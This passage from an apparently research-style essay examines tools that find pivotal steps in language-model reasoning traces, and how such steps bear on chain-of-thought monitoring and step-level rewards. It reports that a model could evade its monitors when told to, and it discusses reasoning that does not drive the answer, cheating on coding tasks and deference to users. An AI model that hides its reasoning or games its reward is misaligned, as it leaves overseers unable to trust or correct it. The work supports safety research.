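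Noise can also make a tool appear to fail on a new task. With 100 rollouts on each side and probabilities near one half, the error in a step's measured effect has a variance of $0.25/100 + 0.25/100 = 0.005$, or a standard deviation of 0.07. If the true effects also have a standard deviation of 0.07, the reliability is 0.5. Now suppose that the true effects in court cases vary half as much. The reliability falls to 0.2, and the expected correlation falls from 0.22 to

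$$0.40 \times \sqrt{0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.14$$

even though the attention measure is exactly as good as before. Using 400 rollouts would bring the reliability of resampling back to 0.5.

Researchers can estimate reliability from data they already have by splitting the rollouts in half. If the effects estimated from the two halves correlate at $r$, the reliability of the full set is $2r/(1+r)$. Reporting the reliability for each task would show whether a low correlation reflects noise.

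### A matched test

No published study compares several tools on both procedural and open-ended tasks using the same model and equally difficult problems, although such a study could be done.

1. Choose one open-weight reasoning model, so that every tool can run on it.
2. Build the tasks from shared material. For a drug case like that of Steven Brooks, a procedural question could ask for the minimum sentence under a long set of rules. A judgement question could ask for a verdict, and an open-ended one for the defence's closing speech. The facts and most of the prompt then stay the same, which removes the risk that a tool only recognises the benchmark.
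3. Fix the outcomes in advance, with two for each task: right or wrong, guilty or innocent, and which of two main arguments the speech relies on. Score the speech's quality separately.
4. Keep only items where the model's outcomes are similarly divided before it starts reasoning, say between 30/70 and 70/30. As the mathematics benchmarks showed, difficulty alone changes how many pivotal steps there are.
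5. Run all the tools on the same traces.
6. Take the steps that each tool ranks highest and, as a control, random steps from similar positions. Replace both and compare the outcomes, using fresh rollouts.
7. For each type of step, report the share that is pivotal, not just the number.

It takes some searching to find judgement questions on which a model's answers divide evenly. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) asked five recent models for verdicts on 100 moral scenarios, three times each. For any one model and setting, the verdict varied on at most seven scenarios, though three of the five models were set to minimise randomness. Ivanova and colleagues had more success with Qwen3-32B, collecting 157 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, on which 10–33% of its answers went against the majority. Their questions would be a good starting point, paired with mathematics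 problems on which the model's answers split in the same proportions.

The replacement test and the rates by type would together separate a failed tool from a different task.

| | Same types of step are pivotal | Different types are pivotal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacing flagged steps changes outcomes more than replacing random ones | The tool transfers, and the tasks look alike | The tool correctly reads a task that works differently |
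| Replacing flagged steps does no more than replacing random ones | The tool misreads the new task | The tool may depend on the types of step it was developed on |

The bottom row applies only if resampling finds pivotal steps in the new task, since without them the other tools have nothing to find.

The test would take a lot of computation. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% rate and a 5% rate requires about 430 steps of each type. Planning made up 15.5% of sentences in Bogdan and colleagues' traces, so getting 430 planning sentences would take about 2,800 sentences in all, or 280,000 rollouts for mathematics alone. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, the test would need about 4,700 steps of each type. Steps from the same trace aren't independent, so the required samples would be somewhat larger than these figures.

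### Monitors that watch the wrong steps

*The cognitive companion* (2026) describes a monitor that watches an AI agent for signs of degraded reasoning and helps it recover. The monitor helped mainly on open-ended tasks and tasks where agents tend to get stuck in loops. On structured tasks, it often made no difference or did harm. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't yet shown how well its probe performs on unseen tasks.

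A monitor tuned to particular types of step could fail in a different way, although this is an inference that no study has observed. Suppose developers find that planning sentences matter most in mathematics and have a monitor check only those. In the invented court trace from earlier, this monitor would catch the two pivotal plans and miss the eight pivotal facts. The share of a type's sentences that are pivotal helps developers decide which sentence to check first, but how much a monitor misses by ignoring a type depends on the number of pivotal sentences of that type.

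OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) has the broadest data on monitors, covering 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can predict a property of a model's behaviour. Some evaluations change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor detects the change's effect on the model. Others use problems with few possible solutions, such as mathematics problems that need a particular theorem, and test whether the monitor can identify which route the model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a property of the output, such as cheating on a coding task.

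Most leading models were fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. Reading the trace was nearly always much better for monitoring than reading only the actions and outputs. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, the set of moral anecdotes OpenAI used to test for deference to the user.

Moral anecdotes aren't always hard to monitor, so moral judgement may not explain the low result. Ivanova and colleagues also tested for deference on Scruples, with the same scoring formula, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.83 when it had seen examples. They studied a different model and selected anecdotes where the user's opinion clearly did or didn't matter, which made the task easier. The low result could therefore come from deference, from the models or from the choice of anecdotes.

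GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessors. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths. According to another passage, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, the decrease appears in the standard evaluations.

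OpenAI also says in its safety overview of Astra that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which the model is told to evade monitoring. OpenAI has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, the risk would be greater for a quick verdict than for a long calculation, because the model could reach the verdict without writing anything revealing.

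*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) recommends using traces to flag unreliable outputs, not to certify good ones. The same approach seems sensible for step-finding tools. Researchers can check a flagged step by resampling, but if a tool flags nothing on a new kind of task, it may just not work there.

### Rewards for steps that did not matter

Developers can also use step-level scores for training, by rewarding a model for individual steps as well as for its final answer. According to *ARBOR* (2026), the step labels come from human annotators, rollouts or activation-based scores, and none of them records how a step depends on earlier ones.

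Noisy labels put most of the reward on steps that don't matter. Suppose a trace has 100 steps, two of which raise the chance of success by 0.3 each, and developers estimate every step's effect from 50 rollouts on each side. When the chance of success is near one half, the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a step with no effect gets a reward or penalty averaging about 0.08 in size. The 98 unimportant steps together get about 7.8 in rewards and penalties, compared with 0.6 for the two that matter. Over many traces, these random rewards and penalties should cancel out, so the noise slows learning more than it misdirects it.

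Systematic errors in ranking steps don't cancel out. In correct responses, most of the steps ranked highest by the critics in Du and colleagues' study were not consequential. If developers rewarded the top-ranked steps, most of the reward would go to steps that only look important, and the model would probably learn to write more of them. Such rewards could produce traces like the one with 13 checks of the same answer, although there is no evidence that they caused that one. The risk seems greater for essays and verdicts, where developers can't label steps by how often rollouts reach the correct answer and may have to rely on a judge.

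Rewarding every step in a trace with a correct answer doesn't solve the problem, because the reward is the same whether or not the trace validly derives the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) distinguishes the correctness of an answer from the validity of its trace.

### Edits that change nothing

Someone debugging a model may try to fix a bad answer by editing the step that seems responsible, but people look for that step in different places. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some participants examined the initial plan, others looked for key assumptions or results, and others watched for repetition. Many found long traces overwhelming, and some had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself.

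Even a careful edit can fail because the answer doesn't depend on the trace. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) estimates this dependence by copying activations between runs. In its pilot tests, the trace's influence reached 0.56 on some logic problems but was almost zero on many question-answering items, where rewriting the trace would presumably change nothing. An edit can also fail because the model ignores unfamiliar text or repeats the mistake later, as in the agent runs where resampling a bad turn didn't help.

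An engineer can check an edit by sampling rollouts from the original trace, the edited trace, and a trace with an unrelated edit elsewhere. Twenty rollouts in each condition would reliably detect only changes of about 44 percentage points or more, so an edit that appears to do nothing in a test this small may still have a moderate effect.

### Closed models and hidden traces

Most causal tests of single reasoning steps have used open-weight models, often with fewer than 40 billion parameters. Developers of closed models rarely let outsiders both continue a partial reasoning trace and inspect the model's internals.

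They also differ in how much reasoning they expose. With Madur's settings, GPT-5.5 returned a summary of its reasoning, while Gemini 3 Flash included its "thoughts". OpenAI compared its own models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from 2025, and two open-weight models, all of which give access to full traces. A summary is of little use for finding pivotal steps because it can merge or omit steps, and the model didn't use it to write its answer.

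Even with full access, researchers may find little reasoning to study. At Madur's light reasoning settings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per moral scenario, about a sentence or two. GPT-5.5 used 84, and Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, used 2,639. Switching reasoning on changed the majority verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude and 9% for Qwen. Unless researchers first matched the length of the traces, comparing pivotal steps between these models would mostly measure how much each one wrote. For the largest closed models, only the developers have both the full traces and the internals needed for the matched test.
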